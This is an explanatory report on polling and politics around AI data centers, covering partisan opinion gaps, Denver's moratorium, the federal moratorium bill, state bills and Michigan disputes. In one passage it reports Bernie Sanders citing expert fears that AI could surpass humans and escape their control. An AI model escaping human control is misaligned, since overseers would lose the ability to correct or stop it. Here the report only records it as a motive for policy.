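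The level of opposition depends heavily on the answers a pollster offers. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 49 percent of respondents opposed new data centers in their area, 22 points fewer than in Gallup's survey. This is probably mainly because Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose construction. A quarter of respondents chose that answer when Annenberg repeated the question in the summer, whereas only about 2 percent gave no opinion in Gallup's survey, which offered four options. A January poll by Public First for POLITICO asked about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home and found 28 percent opposed. The difference between that figure and Gallup's 71 percent in March is therefore weak evidence that opposition grew.

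### Majorities in both parties, but not equal strength

"Bipartisan opposition" can mean that most Republicans and most Democrats oppose data centers, or that the two parties oppose them equally strongly. News coverage usually uses the first sense, as in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that "data centers don't have a partisan friend".

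Gallup found that most Democrats and most Republicans opposed data centers, but Democrats were more likely to be strongly opposed. According to Grist, the survey found 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed, a gap of 12 points. Gallup reports that 56 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of independents and 39 percent of Republicans were strongly opposed, a gap of 17 points between the parties. By these figures, about 75 percent of Democratic opponents felt strongly, compared with about 62 percent of Republican opponents.

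Even so, Republican officials had good reason to worry about the 39 percent of Republicans who strongly opposed a local data center. At most 37 percent favored one, so there were at least as many strong opponents as supporters of any kind. Strong opponents are also the most likely to come to a hearing or sign a recall petition.

Later surveys found a similar pattern, though the majority of Republicans opposed to data centers was usually smaller. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers 1,320 adult citizens interviewed between June 16 and July 19. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* gives a small range for each party in April. The POLITICO figures, taken from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026), are for people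 who voted for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Location asked about | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | In your area | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Change Research | April | Local | 73–76% | 53–55% | About 20 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | In your area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| POLITICO/Public First | July | Within 3 miles of home | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |

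A University of Massachusetts poll in August reportedly found that 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers. Independents also fell between the parties in Gallup's poll and the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, but Annenberg found them about level with Republicans, at 53 percent.

The majorities of Republicans opposed to data centers, at 52 to 55 percent, are too small to be certain. The Annenberg poll's margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. If a third of its respondents were Republicans, their margin would be about 6 points, and the true figure could be below half. Even a figure just under half would be well above the share in favor of a local data center, which was 14 percent among all Annenberg respondents.

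The POLITICO poll is the exception. In July, 33 percent of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles and 34 percent supported one, according to BTW Media. A month later, Heatmap found that opposition among Republicans exceeded support by 43 points, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Trump voters and Republicans don't overlap completely, but that can't explain a difference this large. A third of Trump voters in the POLITICO poll took neither side, and many of them may lean against a data center when pressed for an answer. That would also fit the larger share of Republicans who told Gallup they were only somewhat opposed.

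### Conservative and moderate Republicans

Researchers at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University interviewed 930 registered voters in April. Their report, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), found that 58 percent opposed building data centers in their local area. Among Republicans, 53 percent of conservatives were opposed, compared with 44 percent of moderates. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale program, told Grist he was not sure he had ever seen a chart in which conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were.

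On most energy questions in the same survey, opinion follows the usual party order. For example, 92 percent of liberal Democrats supported wind and solar power on public land, compared with 65 percent of liberal and moderate Republicans and 48 percent of conservative Republicans. The unusual order on data centers fits the distrust of technology companies and the attachment to local control that conservative opponents express at hearings.

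The 9-point difference between conservative and moderate Republicans is weaker evidence than the attention it received suggests. If the sample included about 250 conservative and 130 moderate Republicans, which would be typical for a survey of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be around 11 points, so the result could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that conservative Republicans were not noticeably friendlier to data centers than moderate ones, which is surprising given Trump's support for the construction boom.

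Age may divide opinion about as much as party does. Annenberg found that 70 percent of adults under 30 and 57 percent of those 65 and older were opposed, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans. In Pennsylvania, eight in ten of the youngest likely voters opposed data center development, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). Gallup, however, found no meaningful difference by age in March.

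### Whether the party gap widened

Opposition rose quickly in every poll series that repeated a question. Heatmap asked the same question four times in a year. In August 2025, 43 percent supported a nearby data center and 42 percent opposed it. Opposition rose to 51 percent by February 2026, about 70 percent by May and about 75 percent by August. Strong support fell from 13 percent to 4 percent. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reports 63 percent opposed in July, up 21 points since Emerson last asked. In Annenberg's polling, opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months.

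The POLITICO polls provide the best evidence on whether the parties moved apart, because Public First asked about the same three-mile distance in January and July and published results for both Harris and Trump voters. In January, 33 percent of Harris voters and 26 percent of Trump voters were opposed, a gap of 7 points. By July, the figures were 53 and 33 percent, a gap of 20 points. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes attitudes as both more sour and more polarized.

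Support for data centers fell from 36 to 22 percent among Harris voters and from 45 to 34 percent among Trump voters, so the gap in support grew only from 9 points to 12. The share on neither side shrank from 31 to 25 percent among Harris voters but grew from 29 to 33 percent among Trump voters. Most of the new opponents were therefore Harris voters, while Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to become undecided.

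Change Research's polls stop too early to settle whether the partisan gap widened. In December 2025, 56 percent of Republican-leaning voters and 33 percent of Democratic-leaning ones supported building data centers nationally, a gap of 23 points. In April 2026, support was 47 to 52 percent among Republicans and 23 to 24 percent among Democrats, a gap of 23 to 29 points, so any widening by then was small. Much of the change in the POLITICO series may therefore have come in late spring and early summer, though the two firms asked about data centers in different places.

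Differences in question wording between pollsters are large enough to explain the whole apparent increase in the partisan gap. Gallup's gap was 12 points in March, Annenberg's was 15 in the early summer, and the University of Massachusetts figures imply 24 in August.

The gap may have widened because Democratic politicians took up the issue, and the timing fits. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides presented in August, reports that Democratic voters increasingly associated the case against data centers with their own party. But reaction to Trump would produce the same result. When Public First polled in January, a majority of Americans still backed building data centers in the United States, and views shifted noticeably when the question linked data centers to Trump, E&E News reported. By August, 51 percent of Republicans but only 5 percent of Democrats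 thought Trump had handled AI well, according to UMass Amherst's *Over Two-thirds of Americans Disapprove of President Trump's Handling of Iran War* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people. A data center that voters associate with the president is likely to divide them more than one they associate with an unfamiliar developer.

Growing pessimism about AI is a less likely cause of the overall rise. Annenberg found no significant change in expectations about AI between its two surveys, while opposition to local data centers had jumped by the summer. Opposition was also almost the same regardless of how often people used AI, at 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of heavy users. Distrust of AI may still help explain who opposes data centers, since Public First found considerably more opposition among people who think AI is bad for society. In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising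 sharply, survey says* (2026), Annenberg political scientist Matt Levendusky suggested press coverage and rising electricity bills as reasons for the increase.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with the subject. In a February survey by Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, 43 percent had heard nothing about data center construction in their own community. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that in June few people said they knew a lot about data centers. Opinions based on so little information can change quickly, and could presumably change back.

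### How distance changes the answer

In October, Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about building data centers nationally, in the state and in their own town. Voters split 40 percent to 40 percent on building them nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town, New Jersey Globe (2026) reported. At least 25 percent of voters, or nearly four in ten of the local opponents, must therefore have opposed a data center in their town without opposing construction nationally. "Not in my backyard" accurately describes their position. The other local opponents may have opposed data centers anywhere.

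A second New Jersey survey found a much smaller effect, probably because none of its questions were about the country as a whole. Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026) covers 1,004 adults interviewed from September 24 to 27.

| Location of the data center | Strongly opposed | Somewhat opposed | Total opposed | Total in support |
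|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own town or city | 54% | 18% | 72% | 21% |
| Neighboring county | 42% | 22% | 64% | 26% |
| Anywhere in New Jersey | 39% | 23% | 62% | 30% |

When the poll asked about a data center somewhere in the state rather than in the respondent's town, strong opposition was 15 points lower, while total opposition was only 10 points lower. Ashley Koning, who directs the poll, noted that no group gave majority support to a data center at any of the three distances.

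How close a data center is seems to matter more to Republicans than to Democrats. In Change Research's April survey, about half of Republicans supported data center construction nationally, while 53 to 55 percent opposed it locally. Fewer than a quarter of Democrats supported it even nationally. Polls about a nearby site will therefore usually show both parties opposed, while polls about national policy are more likely to show Republicans split and Democrats opposed. Activists divide in the same way over a national moratorium.

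In New Jersey, the parties differed even on local projects. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll found that 34 percent of Republicans would support a data center in their own town, compared with 19 percent of independents and 14 percent of Democrats. When asked to weigh jobs and tax revenue against electricity use, water use and possibly higher bills, 63 percent of Democrats but only 37 percent of Republicans said the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

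Wanting a law against data centers is also slightly different from opposing one. In an April survey reported in Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers*, 642 New Jersey voters were told that some towns had proposed local bans and asked whether they would support one where they lived. Fifty-six percent said they would, 22 percent said they would not and 21 percent were unsure. Support among Democrats was 64 percent, according to Stockton University's *Most N.J. Voters Would Support Local Data Center Bans*. Larger majorities of voters opposed tax breaks or subsidies to attract data centers (72 percent) and wanted large data centers to supply their own new sources of electricity (84 percent).

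Annenberg asked people about data centers in their own area and found equal opposition among those who live near proposed sites and those who live far from them. Levendusky argues from this that the national rise in opposition is not NIMBYism, but someone with no project nearby who would reject one in the neighborhood may still accept one in another state. The finding does show that people formed opinions without a live proposal nearby. Questions that vary the location, like Stockton's, are a better test of NIMBYism, and the answers suggest that it accounts for a large minority of local opposition.

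### Rural and urban residents

Rural towns have led many of the fights against data centers, but Gallup found no meaningful difference nationally in total opposition between urban, suburban and rural residents. Heatmap's editor, Robinson Meyer, reported that opinion had turned against data centers over the previous year in both rural and urban areas, and across party, age and income groups.

Rural opposition probably stands out because developers seek out farmland and because a large project is a bigger event in a village than in a city. Some evidence suggests that an ongoing dispute hardens opinion. Climate Power (2026) reported in a June memo that voters in rural counties with contentious projects remained less supportive of local data centers. This is hard to reconcile with Levendusky's finding that organized opposition nearby made no difference. However, Climate Power looked specifically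 at rural counties with existing disputes, where residents may have been more skeptical even before the developer arrived.

In Gallup's survey, opposition varied more by region than between rural and urban residents. It was 76 percent in the Midwest, 75 percent in the South, 68 percent in the East and 63 percent in the West.

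## Denver's moratorium and Sanders's call for a national one

On February 23, 2026, Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, and members of the city council announced that the city intended to halt new data centers for several months while it wrote better rules for them. The same day, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, cited Denver's decision in support of a national moratorium, though his aim was to slow down AI.

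### What Denver adopted

Johnston, a Democrat, is a vocal supporter of AI and has pushed the city to use AI products, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He remained supportive in February, saying in Mile High CRE's *Denver Announces Moratorium on New Data Centers* that data centers "strengthen our economy" and calling Denver "pro-business and pro-climate". In a video quoted in The Center Square's *Denver plans to block development of new data centers*, he said the right rules would let the city "build data centers that protect all of our values".

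Johnston also faced angry constituents in Globeville and Elyria-Swansea, north Denver neighborhoods where a local company, CoreSite, was building a 170,000-square-foot data center a few steps from people's homes. The area already had a highway and contamination from old smelters. Residents complained that the city had approved the building without properly notifying them, according to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months* (2026). They had called a meeting for February 24, and Johnston made his announcement the day before.

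Denver's zoning code had no category for data centers. Kevin Flynn, a council member, thought the city had approved CoreSite's building as a storage and trade facility.

Some council members wanted to go further than Johnston. Paul Kashmann, a sponsor of the ordinance, said openly that his view differed from the mayor's. He wanted to find out whether regulations "will or will not make additional data center development possible" in the city. A pause suited both men because it postponed that question.

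The council voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on May 18, after more than two hours of testimony. Some residents wanted a permanent ban. The council president, Amanda Sandoval, apologized to the neighbors for not stopping CoreSite when it asked for a $9 million tax incentive in 2024. Council member Flor Alvidrez voted yes but doubted that the planned task force would achieve anything, according to Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*. She said she had seen the administration set up many task forces, and none had worked out.

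The ordinance bars the city from accepting or processing zoning permits and site plans for any project whose primary use is a data center. It exempts telecommunications facilities and projects that already had permits (Oladimeji, 2026, *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*). CoreSite could therefore finish its first building but not start two more planned for the same campus (Bhakta, 2026, *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*).

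According to Booth (2026), in *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?*, the first phase uses about 18 megawatts and the full campus would draw 65 to 75. The pause therefore held up roughly 50 megawatts, enough for about 40,000 households. Denver was giving up fairly little, because it already has about 50 data centers and was an unlikely place for a hyperscale campus. Colorado lacks the tax breaks that more than 30 other states offer, and the largest developers tend to build where those are available.

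By August, Johnston sounded less friendly to the industry. "This is about putting Denverites over data centers," he said in Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*. The city named the group's 26 members in October, according to Booth and Lenz's *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium* (2026). The council's plan had reserved seven seats for residents, seven for city departments and one for the industry.

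The moratorium runs until May 21, 2027. The group is due to make its recommendations by then, but the council won't take up the resulting rules until that summer, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026). On that schedule, the moratorium would expire before the council adopted the rules. Johnston and the sponsors have agreed that the city should extend it if necessary.

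Denver's neighbor Aurora rejected a moratorium in August, then in November adopted one that lasts through September 2027, as Harford reported in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026).

### Sanders's statement

Sanders said in a February 23 statement from his office that when he first proposed a moratorium, people saw it as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea". "Well, not anymore," he added. He described Johnston as following the lead of city councils and state officials across the country.

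Sanders agreed with those officials that data centers would affect land and water and drive up electricity costs. He also argued for a pause because AI would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs and because some experts feared that it could become smarter than humans and escape their control. He objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide such things without public debate.

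Johnston mentioned none of this in his announcement. Sanders had a point that a moratorium was not a "fringe" idea, since by then probably more than 100 local governments had paused data centers, and a large city with a pro-AI mayor was about to join them. But Sanders's mention of state officials was premature, because no state had yet adopted a moratorium. Denver's decision is good evidence that officials had come to see a pause as normal, but very weak evidence that they wanted to slow down AI.

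### From a coalition letter to a federal bill

The national proposal came from environmental groups. Food & Water Watch called for a full moratorium in October 2025 and believes it was probably the first national organization to do so, according to its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). In December it sent Congress a letter with more than 230 signers, nearly all of them environmental or progressive groups. The letter is mostly about electricity, water and emissions, and lists job losses last among the harms. The signers also blame data centers for most of a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024, a much more confident claim than the evidence on bills supports.

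Sanders endorsed a moratorium in a video eight days later, on December 16. According to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025), he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. Environmental groups had proposed the pause because of data centers' effects on their surroundings, but Sanders did not mention climate and was concerned largely with unregulated AI, employment and children's development.

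On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to impose a national moratorium on AI data centers. Ocasio-Cortez cited electric bills, surveillance by immigration authorities, and sexually explicit fake images. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office again pointed to local action, saying that more than 100 communities had enacted moratoria and 12 states were considering them. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to its report published by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

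### What the bill would stop, and for how long

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers, including work already under way. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Adjoining buildings under the same control count together, so CoreSite's full campus in Denver would exceed the power threshold even though its first phase does not.

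Existing data centers could keep running, and AI companies could keep training models in them. The ban on upgrades might stop the companies from installing newer chips, but the bill does not define "upgrade" either.

The pause has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensured all of the following, and that expressly ended the moratorium:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
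- AI's economic gains benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- Future data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

Only the third condition covers what people complain about at local hearings. Even if Congress passed every rule on water and electricity that residents ask for, construction would still be illegal until Congress also set up a licensing system for AI and a policy on jobs. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium instead, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

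The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean nearly every country. The energy secretary would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water use, power use, noise, emissions, jobs and land deals.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill without cosponsors. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same text in the House on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). By late August, 15 of the House's 435 members were sponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). All were Democrats, including two from Alabama and one from Tennessee. The House bill was still in committee, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence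 Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no hearings on the Senate version. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first.

### How far a zoning pause can serve as a model

| | Denver's ordinance | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | New permits and site plans | Construction and upgrades |
| Permitted projects | Can continue | Must stop |
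| End of the pause | May 21, 2027, or when new rules are ready | When Congress passes the required laws |
| Rules to write in the meantime | Zoning, energy, water, noise | Approval of AI products, jobs, shared wealth, energy, environment, local consent |
| Effect abroad | None | Export ban |

The most important difference is who writes the rules that end the pause. Denver's council can adopt a new zoning code on its own, and it has a deadline and a working group. Congress would need to pass several of the most contested laws in American politics, over the objections of the same industry and perhaps the same president, so a national pause meant to allow time for writing rules could easily become an indefinite ban. Courts have also tended to accept local pauses because they are brief and because officials use the time to make progress. A federal halt without an end date would be harder to defend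 on both grounds.

A national halt would also stop communities that want a data center from approving one. The bill would give them the power to approve or reject projects only after the pause. The Colorado Municipal League, which represents the state's cities, defended Denver on the grounds that "land use and zoning decisions are best made locally", according to 710 KNUS's *Denver plans to block development of new data centers*. The same principle counts against a federal moratorium, which is why Humans First rejects one.

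Still, a federal moratorium could keep developers from moving their projects to towns with weaker rules or a greater need for money, which Denver's ordinance cannot do. Myaisha Hayes of MediaJustice, which signed a second coalition letter in June, argues that developers disproportionately choose low-income communities, communities of color and rural areas. If she is right, hundreds of separate local pauses could make that disparity worse.

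### The case against a general pause, and the replies

Business groups mostly accept the complaints about data centers but oppose moratoriums. Daniel Riley of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation told the council that questions about energy and water were legitimate, but that "a blanket moratorium on an entire industry is not the right tool". The economist Matt Hasan similarly called a national pause "a blunt and economically costly response" in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He would make developers pay the extra power plant and transmission costs they cause. That would help people worried about their bills, but it would not address noise complaints or Sanders's main concern, which is AI.

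Kashmann replied to one business-minded critic that Denver was closed only to "unregulated businesses" that threatened residents' health and welfare. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that a national pause would give states, towns and utility commissions time to pass protections before developers build. The institute asks for a "time-bound" moratorium, but the Sanders bill, which it cites as a strong example, sets no time limit.

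Supporters can also point out that legislators have often failed to pass regulation. In 2026, Colorado's legislature considered one data center bill that offered tax breaks and another that required renewable power and protected consumers from rate increases. Both failed after heavy lobbying on each side. The US House passed a Republican-led bill to shield consumers from data centers' energy costs, but in September a Senate Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, blocked it as too weak and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Construction continued in the meantime, whereas a pause would give the industry a strong reason to want rules passed, because it could not build. This is probably the best argument for leaving the moratorium in Sanders's bill open-ended, but it holds only if the industry would rather accept those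 rules than campaign for repeal.

Supporters also say that regulators know too little. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told a House subcommittee in February that very few data center operators disclose their energy and water use, Gizmodo reported. He said that nondisclosure agreements also hide what new projects will need. The quarterly reports in Sanders's bill would help a lot, but Congress could require them without stopping construction, so poor data is a better argument for disclosure than for a moratorium.

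Republicans in Congress usually object to a national moratorium by citing competition with China. Sanders's bill addresses this with its export ban, which is meant to stop other countries from using American hardware to get ahead. The ban would slow those countries down, but it would not cover chips they already own or make themselves. The bill's findings cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as open to a pause or slowdown. However, both men said other countries would have to do the same, while the bill would halt American construction regardless.

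Free-market conservatives such as Caleb Max, who questioned local restrictions, have even more reason to oppose a federal moratorium, since it would block projects that the seller, the developer and the town all want. Labor unions object because their members would lose work during the pause. Julian Aguilar of the electricians' union told Denver's council that CoreSite's project could provide "ten years of wages and benefits", according to Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction*. Under the federal bill, future data centers would be built with union labor, but that would do little for an electrician who loses a job in 2026.

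Many Democrats want to regulate data centers without halting new ones. Phil Weiser, who won Colorado's election for governor in November, opposed a statewide ban during the campaign. He wanted protections for utility customers, and he wanted developers to disclose their water and energy use and help bring new clean power onto the grid. Denver's working group had similar aims, which suggests that Johnston had more in common with Weiser than with Sanders, even though Johnston, unlike Weiser, supported a moratorium.

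### State moratorium bills

Legislators of both parties introduced moratorium bills in early 2026. By late April, only Maine's had passed even one chamber, according to AP's *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026). The bills faced a broader alliance of opponents than most local boards do, including developers, technology companies, chambers of commerce, labor unions and electric utilities.

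Melanie Sachs, a Democrat, sponsored the Maine bill. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that it would have barred new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, and that Sachs said it would give the state time to consider its policies. The bill passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to Insurance Journal's *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers* (2026). Democratic legislators supported it almost unanimously.

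Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat and then a candidate for the US Senate, vetoed it on April 24. She agreed that a moratorium was "appropriate" and would have signed the bill if it had exempted one data center project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills). The town had struggled since the mill closed and strongly supported the project. Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, as Budion reported in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (2026). The vote was 20 short of the two-thirds needed.

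Vermont's legislature also passed a bill. According to ION Analytics, Republican governor Phil Scott vetoed it because he thought existing regulations already dealt with the concerns, and an override failed there too. New York's bill passed by the largest majorities, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then replaced it with her own narrower moratorium.

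Most other bills did not get that far. The Miami Herald reported in the spring that several in Georgia and one in South Dakota had failed, and that Maryland's had struggled to gain support. Another Georgia bill, which would have barred local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, had not moved past introduction by June, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

Members of both parties sponsored moratorium bills, but all three legislatures that passed one had Democratic majorities. Republican sponsors could not persuade enough of their colleagues in the states their party controlled. Democratic control did not guarantee a moratorium either, as Maryland shows, and two of the three governors who rejected or narrowed a bill were Democrats. Local measures spread much further. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to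 KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

The gap probably has less to do with party than with who stands to lose from a moratorium at each level. A county can often pause data centers before anyone has proposed one there. A state almost certainly contains a town like Jay, along with unions and utilities that have something to lose, and their objections can defeat a bill even if they come from different parties.

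Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, concluded in May that opponents were turning to narrower rules because moratorium bills kept failing (*US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations*, 2026). New York's vote a month later suggests that conclusion was premature. Colorado legislators are drafting several data center bills for 2027, including a moratorium on hyperscale facilities, according to Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026). Weiser has promised to sign regulation, but a statewide pause would conflict with his campaign position.

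### Congress after the election

In November, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority, and his proposals included a federal moratorium on data centers. In February, he had sponsored a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would require data centers to use their own power sources so that other customers' bills would not rise.

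Most of the senators Newsweek listed as possible allies for Hawley want something narrower than a national moratorium. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said he would "certainly support" local moratoria. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called in August for a statewide one, with exceptions for projects that do not raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals. Blumenthal has not publicly called for any moratorium. Hasan told Newsweek that wanting to hold developers accountable is not the same as being ready to stop construction nationwide.

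Sanders wrote after the election that most Americans wanted a data center moratorium and that Democrats had "no more excuses". But most of the polls taken before the election asked about data centers near the respondent's home, and New Jersey voters split evenly on building them nationally.

The Senate has shown more interest in making data centers pay. On November 9 it voted 73 to 25 to open debate on a bill that would require AI companies and developers to cover the power and grid improvements their facilities need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). At least 21 of the 25 opponents were Democrats. The bill would also speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects generally, so some opponents may have had no objection to charging data centers, and some supporters may have cared mainly about faster permits.

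## Michigan: from township fights to the Senate race

At the start of 2026 Michigan had no hyperscale data centers, but it had a generous tax break for them and more than a dozen proposals. Over the next eight months the dispute over data centers moved from township boards into the races for governor and the state's open US Senate seat. By late August both Senate nominees were criticizing data centers.

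### The tax break and Saline Township

In late 2024 Michigan's legislature, then under Democratic control, voted to exempt large data centers from the state's sales and use taxes, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, signed the exemption. Developers qualify if they invest at least $250 million, employ 30 people and meet some other requirements, and the exemption runs through at least 2050, Bridge Michigan reported. Michigan's sales tax is 6 percent, so a developer that buys $5 billion of servers and other equipment saves $300 million.

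The law requires data centers that take the tax break to use municipal water systems with spare capacity and to pay electricity rates high enough that households do not subsidize them. Kevin Hertel, a Democratic state senator and one of the law's lead sponsors, said in December 2025 that these provisions protect residents much better than the policies of more than 30 other states, Shivaram reported. Some Democrats had doubts from the beginning. Representative Dylan Wegela told Barn Raiser, a news site that covers rural areas, that he voted against the tax break because he worried about the environmental impact, but that he had not expected such a large public reaction.

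Few residents noticed the law until developers started looking for land. The first hyperscale proposal to win approval was in Saline Township, a rural community near Ann Arbor, where OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital wanted to build a $7 billion data center on 575 acres. *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach* (Lord, 2026) reports that four of the township board's five members voted against it in September 2025. Related Digital and the landowners then sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled the next month on terms that let the project go ahead.

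The lawsuit was a serious threat because Michigan does not let a community ban a land use for which there is a "demonstrated need". It is unclear whether data centers meet that test. In WKAR's *Data centers could play a role in 2026 midterm election campaigns*, Kelly House, who covers the environment for Bridge Michigan, said a land use attorney had told her that people have to leave town to shop if it has no grocery store, but can use a data center hundreds of miles away. The argument seems sound, but a small township would have to pay lawyers to test it against a developer with far more money.

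The project also needed 1.4 gigawatts of power, enough for about 1.1 million average households. In December 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025) approved contracts for the utility DTE Electric to supply it. DTE had calculated that the contracts would leave its other customers about $300 million better off. The commission has no authority over where developers build or how much water they use.

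Critics objected mainly that the commission approved the contracts without a contested case, a formal proceeding that would have allowed more public input. ELPC, an environmental law group, complained that the commission had relied on its staff's reading of an unredacted file instead of a meaningful public review. The commission did attach conditions, and DTE said it would bear the risk of any costs it failed to recover.

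By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Oracle had broken ground. Whitmer drew criticism for posing for photographs with technology executives at a construction site, according to Fortune (2026). Opponents across the state could now point to a township that was getting a data center even though its board had voted no.

### Ypsilanti Township and the local moratoria

Residents and officials of Ypsilanti Township, also near Ann Arbor, oppose a computing center that the University of Michigan plans to build there with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research. As a state university, Michigan does not need the township's zoning approval, so a local moratorium would not stop the project, and opponents have to persuade the university itself.

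Elsewhere, officials tried to pause projects before a developer could sue. House counted at least 19 Michigan communities with moratoria in early February 2026, lasting from three months to a year. A later Bridge Michigan article describes 19 communities as having "proposed or voted on" moratoria, so some may not have been in force. By then, developers had bought land or pitched projects in at least 16 communities.

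In Howell Township, north of Ann Arbor, residents persuaded the board to adopt a six-month moratorium that covered a $1 billion project backed by Meta on 1,077 acres. House said that a couple of developers had already withdrawn proposals in Michigan because of public resistance. A short moratorium can end a project because some companies, she explained, would rather move to a more welcoming community than wait a year.

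The coalition in northern Michigan looked much like the one in Nebraska. In Kalkaska County, a company called Rocklocker proposed a data center on 1,440 acres of state-owned land. On April 11, about 40 people protested in nearby Traverse City. Ryan Wagner, the chair of the county Republican Party, told the crowd, "I feed my kids off this land." He appeared beside Mitch Distin, a Democratic candidate for the state legislature.

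An April Emerson College poll of 519 likely primary voters in Michigan found that 55 percent opposed a data center in or near their community and 27 percent supported one. Opposition was 63 percent among likely Democratic primary voters and 45 percent among likely Republican ones. Progress Michigan's *New Poll* (2026) found that a majority of residents favored pausing construction while local governments wrote protections, though Progress Michigan is an advocacy group that supports such protections.

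### The bills in Lansing

State legislators responded with bills to repeal the tax break, bar officials from signing nondisclosure agreements, limit water and energy use, and halt construction. In February, Representative Jennifer Wortz, a Republican, introduced the moratorium bill, which would have stopped data center construction throughout Michigan until April 2027. House said some legislators who had voted for the tax break were by then expressing concern about the industry.

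Whitmer, the Democratic governor, called repeal of the tax break a nonstarter and said she would veto it, although many Democrats disliked the tax break. Matt Hall, the Republican speaker of the state House, opposed a moratorium and was blocking a fellow Republican's bill to impose one, but he was somewhat more open to changing the tax break. Voters who opposed data centers therefore could not get what they wanted simply by choosing a party. House thought all of the main proposals were long shots.

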